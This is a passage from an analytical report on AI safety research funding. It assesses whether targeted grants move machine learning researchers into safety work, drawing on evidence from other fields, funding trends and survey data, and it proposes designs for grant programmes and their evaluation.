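Other funders have also tried to attract mainstream machine learning researchers. In December 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme open to applicants with no experience in alignment. It disbanded the team behind the programme in May 2024. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited applications from people who had barely thought about the 21 research areas in its call. Neither funder seems to have published a comparison of what its grantees worked on before and after their grants.

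Some programmes make little attempt to find newcomers. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, distributes part of a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to academics. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says the organisation considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it can't evaluate more. One grant went to Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich for work on attacks such as data poisoning, a subject he was already well known for. Nomination is an easy way to find good people, but experts can nominate only those they have heard of. The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in its latest cohort, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists established safety groups such as Apollo Research among them.

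The most ambitious new programme is AI Forge, which NSF and the US defence research agency DARPA launched in June 2026. It covers interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control, and robustness against attack. NSF had excluded research on adversaries from its 2023 call, so a professor who already works on attacks is now eligible without changing research topic. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that industry neglects many problems that matter for national security because they have no immediate commercial use. In a longer report, DARPA (2026) says that a focus on security and reliability helps to "steer the broader AI community".

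Interest has been high, with nearly 130 responses to a request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. The terms suit people who can start at once. Awards last 12 months, with a maximum budget of $1.5 million in the first cycle, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website where universities apply. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, and the lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project.

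A year is too short for a professor to learn a new field and train students in it. Nowak would have to find people who already knew the subject, which would be easier if she had a project under way. The likely winners are therefore established specialists, or large groups that can reassign staff quickly. NSF's *AI Forge* refers to building "a durable research ecosystem", but the programme can do that only if the same teams keep winning, or if other funders take over when each year's funding ends. GovSignals expects a new call about every six months. The programme's site lists 129 participating institutions and, so far, no active projects.

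### Comparisons that funders could still make

UK AISI is the only one of these funders that asks directly whether its money makes a difference. Its separate Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project, invites proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. This comes close to making redirection a condition of the grant. But applicants have every reason to say their research depends on the funding, and may not know whether it does.

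The Alignment Project allows a better test, because the winners can be compared with 41 finalists who were not funded. Each finalist was meant to spend four weeks improving a proposal with a researcher assigned by the funder, so both groups had much the same preparation. If researchers vary as much as in the earlier lottery example, the standard error would again be about 4 points, so an evaluator would probably detect a funding effect of 12 points and miss one of 5. The evaluator would also have to allow for the fact that the panel presumably picked the people it thought most likely to succeed.

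The roughly 700 applicants eliminated at the first stage could help measure the effect of applying. They had written at most about 1,200 words on the problem, the timetable and the budget, far less than the finalists. If preparing a proposal changes what people study, the losing finalists should move further toward alignment than those eliminated earlier. The Swedish study made a similar comparison and found a gap too small to interpret. Four weeks with a specialist is a stronger intervention than the Swedish one, but the institute had again picked the finalists for their promise.

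The Alignment Project's grantees will need several years to publish enough for either test, but FLI's have already had more than a decade. FLI's records should identify about 260 unsuccessful applicants, and an evaluator could track the machine learning researchers among them from 2010 to the present. Open Philanthropy said in 2015 that it could not share the rejected proposals, so FLI would have to do the study itself or give someone else access.

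## Whether machine learning differs from the fields studied

Until someone makes those comparisons, safety funders have to rely on evidence from other fields. The argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. In biomedicine, energy research and the other fields studied, targeted grants mostly went to people already close to the funder's subject, and any lasting change in their research was small.
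2. This happened because changing subject is costly, and because researchers who need money can often get it without changing much.
3. Machine learning researchers are in a similar position.
4. Therefore, safety grants will mostly go to people already close to safety and will have small lasting effects.

Machine learning researchers could be easier or harder to move with grants than researchers in the fields studied. Their projects are quick and often cheap, which should make it easier for them to switch. But companies offer them far more than any grant does, and the whole field recently changed subject without a call for proposals.

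### Short projects and borrowed models

Machine learning turned very quickly to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, looked for papers on these models among 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences. The share rose from about 2 per cent in 2022 to 10 per cent in 2023 and 35 per cent in 2024. Some of this rise is artificial, because the team searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, and one of the eight conferences covers only language models and first met in 2024. Even so, it seems unlikely that a third of biomedicine would take up a new subject in two years.

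Low costs probably helped. The median project in a survey by Hao and colleagues took 123 days, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in machine learning. At the rates given earlier, 123 days of a doctoral student's time costs about $30,000. Researchers most often used the Llama models, which anyone can download and modify. Petra Nowak could have a student try a safety project for a few months, using a public model and another group's code, before deciding whether to apply for a grant. A biologist who first has to buy a $100,000 instrument can't try a new topic as cheaply.

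The survey covered only people who had made a paper public, so it missed abandoned projects. A newcomer would probably need longer than 123 days. The conference figures count papers, not people. New students may have written many of those papers, and a vision researcher who attaches a language model to her image classifier may not have moved far from her earlier work. The figures show that the field can change direction quickly, but not that established professors changed direction too.

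Cheap projects also don't preserve a professor's reputation when she moves to a new research area. Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty across many fields, and Nowak would still give up some of the standing she had earned in twelve years of work on image recognition.

### Scarce computing

Some safety questions need far more computing power than the typical academic has. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. It also cites a survey from that year in which the typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for renting computers online. A professor with four GPUs can test a finished model for deception, but can't train a series of large models from scratch to see when deception first appears. Only 13 per cent of the papers that Hao and colleagues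 examined dealt with this initial stage of training, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

Researchers may not regard computing power as their main problem. *Resource Democratization* (2024), a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found that respondents were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than of computing power. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers on most points. But people tend to choose projects that fit the machines they have. The median foundation model paper used four GPUs, the same number that the typical academic could get. Researchers who never consider projects that need 400 GPUs would not report a shortage.

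For a safety funder, scarce computing mostly affects which subjects a researcher can easily move into. Nowak could easily start work on detecting unfamiliar images or testing a public language model. Research on how large models acquire their goals would be harder for her to take up, even if she already knows the mathematics, unless the grant or a public facility supplies the machines. The main American public facility is a pilot programme that supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF is now turning it into a permanent service.

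### Salaries, gifts and grants

Industry pay affects who is left in universities to apply for research grants, although the grants don't compete with it directly, since they mostly support students and equipment. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to employment records. In 2021, the top 1 per cent in industry earned $1.94 million and the top 1 per cent in universities earned $392,000, in 2015 dollars. One year of that gap is nearly twice Nowak's whole three-year grant, none of which she could keep as a bonus. The top offers have since become much larger. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*).

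By 2019, 68 per cent of the researchers in the American data worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001. Some of the remaining professors have turned down much higher salaries, perhaps because they wanted to choose their own subjects. If so, they may be harder to move with money than the average biomedical scientist. Others may have stayed because they never got an offer or because they like teaching. Nobody seems to have tested whether professors with better outside offers respond less to targeted calls.

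Industry pay is a more immediate threat to a grant's lasting effects. Akcigit and colleagues found that young researchers account for most of the growing movement from universities to companies, and that people who leave for good publish 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average. Even new doctoral graduates receive very large offers, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), though the professors it interviewed disagreed about whether this is a brain drain. Both of Nowak's students might take what they learned about unfamiliar images to a company. An evaluator who relied on publications might wrongly conclude that they had given up the subject. The funder would probably be pleased if they joined a safety team, but they might equally be improving a product.

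Academic machine learning may also depend less on grants than biomedicine does, and a professor who can publish without a grant has little need to change subject to get one. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined funding acknowledgements at ten leading AI conferences. Large technology companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent. At the machine learning conferences, 53 per cent of papers acknowledged no funding.

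But the 53 per cent figure overstates this independence. A company's employees have no grant to acknowledge, some authors leave funders out, and a student on a teaching salary still needs somebody to fund it. Hao and colleagues found that, among the few foundation model papers that gave their type of funding, about 85 per cent had government money, 29 per cent had corporate money and 10 per cent had foundation money, with some having more than one kind. Public grants therefore still matter a good deal to the groups a safety funder wants to reach.

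Company money may itself influence research. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' support for universities and conferences with the tobacco industry's, and argue that this support affects which questions academics ask. They say they can't prove that the companies intend this, and their comparison doesn't measure how much anyone's research changed. If they are right, some professors who take a safety grant are replacing one funder's influence on their research with another's.

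### Fewer open grants in the United States

American professors have had more reason to consider targeted grants since 2025. According to Allen and Taufer, NSF made about 20 per cent fewer new grants that financial year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent, although its total funding held steady.

The next year was worse. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that NSF's computing directorate had made 474 grants by 5 July 2026, compared with an average of 838 by that point in 2021–24. NSF caught up a little over the summer. In August, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese report of an article in *Nature*, put the likely total for the year at about 6,100 new grants across all subjects, 46 per cent below the 2021–24 average. One reason was that NSF had begun paying for most new grants in full upfront,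 so the same budget covered fewer. It had also moved $1 billion into a central account that its core programmes couldn't use. An NSF employee said most of that was for a programme on major research challenges, including AI.

Federal money is moving from open grants toward subjects the government has chosen. Congress gave NSF's research account the same amount in 2026 as in 2024, but computing and the five other traditional directorates together lost $860 million (Widder, 2026, *IMHO*). Meanwhile, the government has pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). AI researchers may find it easier than sociologists to replace a lost grant, but a safety funder will often be competing with other targeted grants.

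An invented example shows how this changes a professor's choice. Suppose an open grant is worth $600,000. If its success rate falls from 26 to 19 per cent, the average value of an application falls from $156,000 to $114,000. An application to a safety call that pays $800,000 to one applicant in eight is worth $100,000 on average. That was 36 per cent less than an application to the open grant and is now only 12 per cent less, although the safety funder has changed nothing. If this draws in so many new applicants that only one in eleven wins, the value falls to about $73,000, which is again about 36 per cent less.

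Researchers are already looking for money elsewhere. *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026) reports that Peter Stone, an AI researcher who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, is increasingly seeking funding from foundations and from companies such as Honda. One study he wants to fund would examine how self-driving vehicles in a fleet can learn from one another's mistakes and make roads safer. That counts as AI safety under a broad definition. A safety funder who paid for the study might allow it to happen when it otherwise wouldn't, but would not have changed the direction of Stone's research.

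The funding shortage could make safety grants less or more effective at changing what people study. Leydesdorff and Gauthier's comparison of Dutch and Canadian scientists suggests that groups short of money are the most likely to relabel existing projects. On the other hand, many rejected applicants in the Swedish study probably found other funding for similar work, which may be why winning seemed to add nothing. An American professor who is turned down for a safety grant in 2026 has fewer other sources of funding, so winning one may change her research more.

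Nowak may also have fewer people to put on a new subject. Deng reports that 55 major research universities admitted 15 per cent fewer doctoral students in 2026 than in 2025. If Nowak has no new students, she can start safety work only by taking someone off image recognition.

### Where the growth in safety research came from

Safety research has grown quickly, and most of the growth has no visible link to safety funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences:

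| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Other counts are much larger because they include more publications and define safety more broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 200 times the number at the three conferences from 2019 to 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that output grew by 312 per cent from 2018 to 2023 but made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.

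The conference study also searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers it could check (about 16 per cent) had one. Over the whole period, 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy, far more than any other philanthropic funder. Even if none of those 120 would have existed without its money, the total would have been about 2,200 instead of 2,328.

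These figures understate the funders' influence. The search missed some acknowledgements, and a professor with an NSF safety grant may not have counted as linked to a safety funder. Funders may also have paid for early papers that led other people to take up the subject. But direct grants to professors were too few and came too late to explain the sudden rise in 2024. NSF announced its 11 safety projects in 2023. Even if each had produced five papers at these conferences in 2024, those papers would account for only a fifth of that year's increase.

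The arrival of capable language models better explains the growth in safety papers. About 95 per cent of them date from 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Language models gave researchers something new to study and made some old worries concrete. Safety papers might have multiplied even if nobody had become more interested in safety. Suppose one in eight papers on foundation models consistently concerns safety. If papers on these models rise from 2 to 35 per cent of all papers, those on safety rise from 0.25 to about 4.4 per cent.

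Changes in where people publish may also have inflated the conference figures. Jurgens found that established language researchers now send far more of their work to general machine learning conferences. A paper on harmful chatbot answers that would once have gone to a language conference might now appear in the count. Safety researchers who used to post their work online may also now submit more of it to conferences.

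There is less evidence on student demand. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs people new to safety research with mentors, led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation on the list. This suggests that some of the growth came from people at the start of their careers, whom a study of established professors would miss. Public concern about AI may have encouraged both students and professors, but it grew at about the same time as the models improved, so these counts can't separate the effect of public concern from that of better models.

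National figures also give little evidence that grants drove the growth. According to ETO's *AI safety*, the number of safety articles grew from 2019 to 2024 by 66 per cent in the United States, 119 per cent in Britain and 365 per cent in China. The best-documented grant programmes are American and British, yet growth was fastest in China. The comparison is rough because China started with fewer articles.

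### Why growth during a programme proves little

An evaluator could estimate a programme's effect by comparing the growth of its subject with that of a similar subject that had no funding call. Suppose papers on the funder's subject rise from 100 to 400 during the programme, while papers on the other rise from 50 to 175. The second subject grew by a factor of 3.5, so the first would probably have reached 350 papers without the programme. The programme would then account for about 50 of the 300 extra papers.

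Even this comparison can mislead, because funders don't choose subjects at random. They may issue a call because researchers have started talking about a problem, in which case interest in the subject caused both the call and the growth. The call may also draw people away from the comparison subject, which would slow that subject's growth and make the programme look more effective than it was.

Interpretability became the largest safety subject at the three conferences, with 657 papers, although none of the summaries of NSF's 11 safety projects mentioned it. This shows that NSF's programme wasn't necessary for the subject to grow. Grants may still have had an influence, because other funders supported some of the work.

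### What researchers think of safety

A researcher who thinks a problem is unimportant will need more persuading to work on it. Survey results on how common this attitude is vary widely, largely because their questions differ.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers collected from 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. About 4 per cent each named errors and other performance problems, bias, and the difficulty of understanding how models work, all of which some funders would count as safety.

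Asking researchers for their single greatest worry doesn't show how many think a lesser worry deserves research. When Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for asking researchers to put probabilities on catastrophe, which they think hides uncertainty and leaves out other ways of seeing risk. But *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already found that 68 per cent of machine learning researchers said safety, broadly defined, should have more priority than it did.

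Researchers can easily agree that somebody should do more safety research without being willing to give up a project of their own to do it, and none of these results shows how many would. People with strong views were probably also more likely to answer the surveys. Only about 8 per cent of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited responded.

Some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already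 worry may be more likely to read about them. If learning does increase concern, preparing a safety proposal could change some minds, but only among people curious enough to start one.

A funder can fill a programme without persuading sceptics. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from a list of about 165,000 people who had recently published AI papers. If alignment and control are the main worry for 4 per cent of them, that is about 6,600 people, roughly eight times the number of applications to the UK's Alignment Project. Many would be students or uninterested in applying, but the rest could still supply plenty of good proposals.

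### Which findings should transfer

Grant calls in machine learning are also likely to attract mostly people already close to the subject, because this pattern requires only a large pool of researchers and a small number of awards, and machine learning has both. Cheap projects and public models may make it easier for more people to enter the field, but researchers' beliefs will also affect who applies.

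Relabelling should also occur in machine learning, and may be more common there because researchers disagree about what safety means, they can plausibly say that much ordinary work on language models improves it, and many American groups now need money. The field's rapid change makes before-and-after comparisons even less reliable than in biomedicine.

Myers's figure for how much money it takes to move a scientist should not be applied directly to machine learning, because it reflects biomedical equipment, careers and grants. Machine learning researchers might move for less if a project takes four months and uses a public model, or for more if it needs scarce computing or a sceptic's consent.

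It is uncertain whether winning a safety grant has much effect once someone has applied. The Swedish result may hold where rejected applicants can find other funding, as many AI researchers could until recently, but it is a poorer guide to the United States in 2026.

Whether any change will last is also hard to predict. A professor who can easily move into safety research can also leave when another subject becomes popular. But if safety research keeps growing, she will have more colleagues, reviewers and students in it than the first grantees had in 2015, and so less reason to leave.

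## Choices in designing a programme

A safety funder has to decide whom to pay, and on what terms, before anyone knows how well evidence from other fields applies to machine learning. These decisions depend largely on whether the funder mainly wants to get safety research done or to recruit new people to do it, since the two goals often call for different grantees.

### Whom to fund

Funders can't change the content of research directly, because any change depends on which problems, objects and methods researchers choose (Laudel and Gläser, 2014). Jochen Gläser's *How can governance change research content?* (2019) describes researchers as "obligatory passage points" and lists coercing, equipping and inducing them among the tools of science governance, according to Nielsen's review *Science and public policy* (2020). A foundation has little power to coerce a professor, but it can equip people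 who already want to do safety work or induce others to take it up. On this view, researchers already in the field are the natural people to fund, because the funder doesn't have to pay to bring them into it.

Experienced teams also seem to do more influential work. In *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, Alnor (2026) measured how much the teams behind nearly a million biomedical papers had previously published on each paper's topic. Papers by more experienced teams were more likely to be among the most cited 5 per cent. This is only a correlation, and teams may stay with a topic because their work on it is going well.

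Funding people already in the field recruits nobody new. If they have plenty of money, it may not produce much extra research either.

Researchers whose field is one step away from safety work, like Petra Nowak, can keep most of their methods and start producing useful work within months. But because their old work looks so similar to safety work, it is especially hard to tell whether a grant changed what they work on, or whether they relabelled existing work or would have moved into safety anyway.

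Experts from distant fields cost more to move, though they can bring methods that AI safety lacks, as the economists in the UK's Alignment Project did. They don't have to acquire all the experience themselves if they work with an established safety researcher. Alnor measures a team's experience by adding up the earlier work of all its members, so a team with one such researcher would count as experienced. A funder could require newcomers to apply with such a partner, but a partner who joins several of these projects will have less time for their own research.

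A professor's career stage may matter too. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traced more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines. After tenure made their jobs permanent, they did more novel and riskier work, but fewer of their papers were highly cited. A comparison of academics at the same career age who got tenure in different years showed that the change was closely tied to the tenure year. Newly tenured professors may therefore be unusually open to a new subject, though the study gives no evidence that they would choose AI safety.

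Doctoral students have no earlier reputation to give up, and they may have decades of research ahead of them. Funding one for five years at about $90,000 a year costs $450,000, which isn't especially cheap. They also need supervisors who know the subject, and many will leave for companies. Selection is a problem here as well, because a student who applies for a safety fellowship is probably already interested in safety. The best argument for also recruiting professors is that each can supervise students for years, including students other funders pay for.

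### Size and length

In their survey, Myers and Tham asked professors how they would use an imaginary grant, and randomly varied its amount from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years.

Larger grants did not make the professors more likely to pursue new directions. Doubling the size of a grant raised the share who would enlarge their ongoing projects by about 2 percentage points and lowered the share who would pursue less related projects by about 1 point. The second effect could be due to chance, since Myers and Tham tested ten effects at once. The length of the grant made no clear difference to either choice. One explanation they offer is that a new project needs people who are hard to find, such as a postdoc with the right skills, so a professor can explore with a little money but can't easily spend a lot.

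A larger safety grant will usually fund more safety work, because the grant restricts what a professor can work on. But the experiment suggests that a funder shouldn't expect extra money to make researchers more willing to explore.

Longer grants increased some professors' willingness to take risks. The effect of doubling the length was about 7 percentage points larger for tenured professors than for untenured ones, who may face a decision about their jobs long before a ten-year grant ends.

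In a second experiment, Myers and Tham described two grants, the second longer than the first, and asked how much money the second would need to offer to be equally attractive. They summarised the answers with a formula:

value of a grant ∝ amount^0.77 × years^0.23

By this formula, $800,000 over three years is worth about the same to a professor as $685,000 over five. A funder could offer two more years and save $115,000, but the annual budget would fall from $267,000 to $137,000, which would support one and a half students instead of three. With a grant of the average size in the experiment, professors would give up only about $57,000 for an extra year.

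In 2015 one NIH institute introduced grants that were about 30 per cent longer but offered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent less money. Some scientists welcomed the stability and the freedom to pursue new directions, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

The terms also affect who applies. Myers and Tham expected professors to care more about a grant's length if, for example, their research was cheap or they found it hard to raise money elsewhere. The fifth of the sample expected to care most would give up $71,000 for another year, compared with $44,000 for the fifth expected to care least. A long, modest grant should therefore appeal most to people with few other sources of money, who may also be the most likely to relabel their existing work. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how the winners do their research.

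These answers are about hypothetical funding, and the effects are small, so they give a funder little reason to think that a five-year grant will keep people in AI safety when a three-year grant would not. The practical argument for longer grants is that they give a professor time to publish on the new subject before she has to apply for her next grant.

A funder could also divide the money into stages. With $10 million, it could give 40 researchers $50,000 each to try a safety project, then award $500,000 each to the 16 who made the best use of it. It would base the second decision on actual research, which is harder to relabel as safety work than a proposal is. But $50,000 won't support a student for a year, so the first stage would favour groups that already had a student to spare.

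### Finding applicants

A narrow call makes it harder for researchers to relabel existing work. If a funder asks for ways to detect unfamiliar hospital scans without improving the classifier's accuracy, Nowak can't submit her usual work. But a few specialists may already be doing what the call describes, and they will be the strongest applicants. A broad call reaches people with ideas the funder hadn't thought of, but it also lets many of them fit existing projects to it.

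The selection criteria may matter more than how broad the call is. A funder that invites newcomers and then scores them on previous safety papers will mostly fund specialists. It could instead reserve half of its grants for people with no such papers and judge them on their skill with the methods they propose to use, though some of these applicants would already be working on unpublished safety projects.

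Staff can also go looking for subjects and people. ARPA-E, whose grantees moved closer to their new topics than other energy researchers did, searches for what it calls "white space". *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (National Academies, 2017) describes this as approaches that are new or greatly underexplored, and gaps left by companies and other government programmes. A safety programme manager might notice that nobody is studying some failure of medical classifiers, list the image recognition groups with the right skills, and visit them. She could reach professors who would never read a call for safety proposals.

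Such managers are expensive, though, and a programme depends heavily on their judgement. It is also hard to tell whether they have recruited anyone. By mid-2015, 581 journal articles and 74 patents had acknowledged ARPA-E's support, but those totals don't show how many of the researchers were new to energy.

Nomination is cheaper than a public call, but according to *Grantmaking*, even FAR.AI, which relies on nomination, plans to issue public calls as well. A funder using nomination could reach people outside the field by asking each expert to name somebody who has never published on safety.

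### If applying changes people

Rejected applicants in Sweden moved toward the funder's subject about as far as winners did, either because applying led them to move or because they were already moving. The right design for a programme depends on which explanation is correct.

If applying for a grant itself moves researchers towards safety work, a funder should want many serious applicants from outside the field. It should advertise widely, ask for proposals that require new reading and new collaborators, and arrange meetings between applicants and safety researchers. The work of applying would then contribute to the programme's goal. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) argues more generally that competition need not lead to excessive effort if the effort itself serves the public good.

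Unsuccessful applicants would also deserve help. A four-month student project costs about $30,000, so a funder could spend $600,000 to let 20 losing finalists try a small version of what they proposed. It could also pass good proposals to other funders.

Mancuso and Broström also conclude in their working paper that if a funder has most of its influence through the call, it can spend less effort checking on grantees and be more tolerant when they depart from their plans.

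If applicants were already moving into AI safety, the funder should stop counting them as recruits and choose projects for the value of the research. It should also keep applications as short as it can, because if 160 people each spent a month on a proposal, that would be more than 13 years of work that changed nobody's direction. To recruit people, the funder would have to reach them before they became interested, perhaps through visits or summer schools.

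A funder that doesn't know which explanation is right can ask for two-page proposals first, then request longer ones from only the most promising applicants. This wastes little time if applying has no effect, and still gives the finalists a reason to learn the subject.

### How much freedom to allow

Researchers often change their plans for reasons unrelated to the funder. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers in several countries and found that they commonly changed direction between grant and publication. Almost all mentioned lucky discoveries, and several said these had come from failed work. Collaborators also prompted changes by bringing new data and expertise, and institutions could force them, as when they moved malaria researchers onto COVID-19.

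Many who had changed direction said their funding gave them a "protected space" to do so. One compared funders to trains, which can reach only a fixed destination, and jeeps, which can explore. Coburn recommends that funders offer some flexible grants, tolerate failure, support collaboration and give researchers more long-term stability. Twenty-one interviews can't show how often each influence matters, and researchers have an incentive to tell funders that they need more freedom.

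Other work suggests the same. *The Impact of Changing Funding and Authority Relationships on Scientific Innovations* (Whitley, Gläser and Laudel, 2018) argues that standard project lengths and budgets make unconventional research harder. Myers and Tham also describe a study of leading biomedical scientists by Pierre Azoulay and co-authors. Scientists with grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which are larger, longer and less restrictive than NIH's, were more likely to change direction, and they produced more papers with very high impact and more with very low impact. The study can't separate the effect of freedom from the effects of money and time.

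A targeted funder cares what researchers work on, so Coburn's advice does not settle how much freedom to give them. Nowak could decide in the first year that accuracy interests her more than unfamiliar images and, if she had complete freedom, spend the rest of the grant on it. If she had no freedom, she would have to finish testing a detector she already knew didn't work.

The funder could require her to work on the problem but let her choose the method. If her detector failed, she could study why radiologists notice unfamiliar scans that classifiers miss, since that addresses the same danger. If she wanted to return to ordinary recognition, she would have to give back the unspent money. The funder must be able to tell whether a new project still addresses the problem, which is one more reason to employ staff who know the subject.

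Coburn also suggests an experiment comparing traditional grants with flexible ones. A safety funder could run it by randomly assigning its grant winners to one type or the other, then checking which group did more safety work.

### The cost of a lasting move

These choices affect the cost of recruitment. In a hypothetical programme, a funder spends $10 million on 20 grants of $500,000 each. Twelve of the grantees are already in safety or moving there, and the other eight are outsiders. The grants lead four of the outsiders to move into safety, while the other four relabel their existing work. Two of the four who move are still working on safety three years after their grants end. The programme has produced two lasting moves, at $5 million each.

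The formula is:

cost per lasting move = budget ÷ (number of grants × share from outside × share of outsiders moved × share of those moved who stay)

Changing one share at a time gives the following results. The fractions are averages over many such programmes.

| Programme | Outsiders | Moved by the grant | Still there three years later | Cost per lasting move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4 | 2 | $5 million |
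| 50% from outside, up from 40% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | $4 million |
| 60% of outsiders move, up from 50% | 8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | $4.2 million |
| 60% of those moved stay, up from 50% | 8 | 4 | 2.4 | $4.2 million |

Because the shares multiply, doubling any of them halves the cost. Adding ten percentage points helps most when they go to the smallest share, which in this example is the share from outside. In practice, the share who stay may well be the smallest. After their grants ended, the targeted grantees Madsen and Nielsen studied were hardly further from their earlier work than other grantees. If only 10 per cent stayed, a lasting move would cost $25 million. Raising that share to 20 per cent would cut the cost to $12.5 million, while raising the share from outside to 50 per cent would cut it only to $20 million.

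The shares also affect one another. Suppose the funder fills 80 per cent of its places with outsiders by recruiting people from distant fields. If the grant moves only a quarter of these 16 people, and only a quarter of those stay, the funder gets one lasting move for its $10 million. It has recruited twice as many outsiders, but the cost per lasting move has doubled. A funder should therefore prefer outsiders whose current work is close enough to AI safety for them to succeed, and who are likely to find colleagues and further money there.

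The formula counts the whole budget as a recruitment cost, although all 20 grants also pay for research. If the funder would have been willing to pay $300,000 for the safety research from each grant, recruitment cost only $4 million, or $2 million for each lasting move. A programme that recruits almost nobody can still be worthwhile if the research is good enough.

The formula also leaves out any effect that applying has on unsuccessful applicants. Suppose 160 people applied for the 20 grants, 100 of the 140 who were turned down were outsiders, and preparing a proposal led 4 per cent of those outsiders to move into safety work permanently. That would add four lasting moves to the original two and cut the cost per lasting move from $5 million to about $1.7 million.

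### Building in an evaluation

A funder can replace some of these guesses with measurements if it plans to do so before the call opens. For the same $10 million programme, the evaluation could work like this:

1. Write down what counts as safety work, with rulings on borderline cases. A paper on unfamiliar images might count only if it improves detection among models of equal accuracy.
2. Record every applicant's recent papers, current grants and students, so that there is a baseline for the whole group.
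3. Have reviewers sort the 160 proposals. The funder supports the five best, rejects 110, and draws lots among the other 45 for the remaining 15 grants.
4. Collect all papers from the 45 groups in the draw, during the three-year grant and for three years after it. The people who classify the papers should not know who won.
5. Compare the share of safety papers among winners and losers. A winner who turns the money down still counts as a winner, because dropping such people would undo the benefit of drawing lots.

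If each group publishes five papers a year, the evaluator has to classify about 2,000 papers, including those from the three years before the grant. A language model could do most of this work, with people checking a sample and all the borderline cases.

Suppose that in the three years after the grant, 30 per cent of the winners' papers are on safety, compared with 22 per cent of the losers'. Across 15 winners, the difference of 8 percentage points is equivalent to 1.2 groups working entirely on safety. The 15 grants cost $7.5 million, or about $6.3 million for each full group's worth of lasting change. The funder can calculate this without deciding whether the grant redirected any individual professor.

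One programme of this size would be too small to detect such a difference reliably. If researchers vary as much as in the earlier lottery example, the standard error is about 6.3 points, and the evaluator would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 18 points. Pooling five similar draws would reduce that minimum to about 8 points. One funder could hold one draw a year for five years, or five funders could each hold one in the same year if they agreed on a definition of safety work.

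The funder should also track the 110 rejected applicants. Comparing them with matched researchers who never applied would show whether they also moved toward safety, although they aren't a fair comparison group for the winners. Holders of open grants, whom Brady and colleagues use, would be another useful comparison group.

The evaluator should also record what other funding the unsuccessful applicants received and where the professors and their students work three years after the grant. The evaluator should decide in advance how to count someone who does unpublished safety research at a company.

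The draw covers only the proposals whose order reviewers are least sure of, which should answer funders who object that a lottery gives money to weaker ones. Britain's public Metascience Unit has already produced evidence on partly random awards, according to IFP, an American think tank. A professor who loses a draw also learns that reviewers thought her proposal good enough to fund, which may encourage her to try again.

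A funder that made awards in 2027 could report in 2030 on whether the grantees had moved into safety work, and in 2033 on whether they had stayed. It would probably have to choose its next grantees before the 2033 result arrived, but it could use the 2030 result to judge whether researchers from outside the field were changing their work at all.
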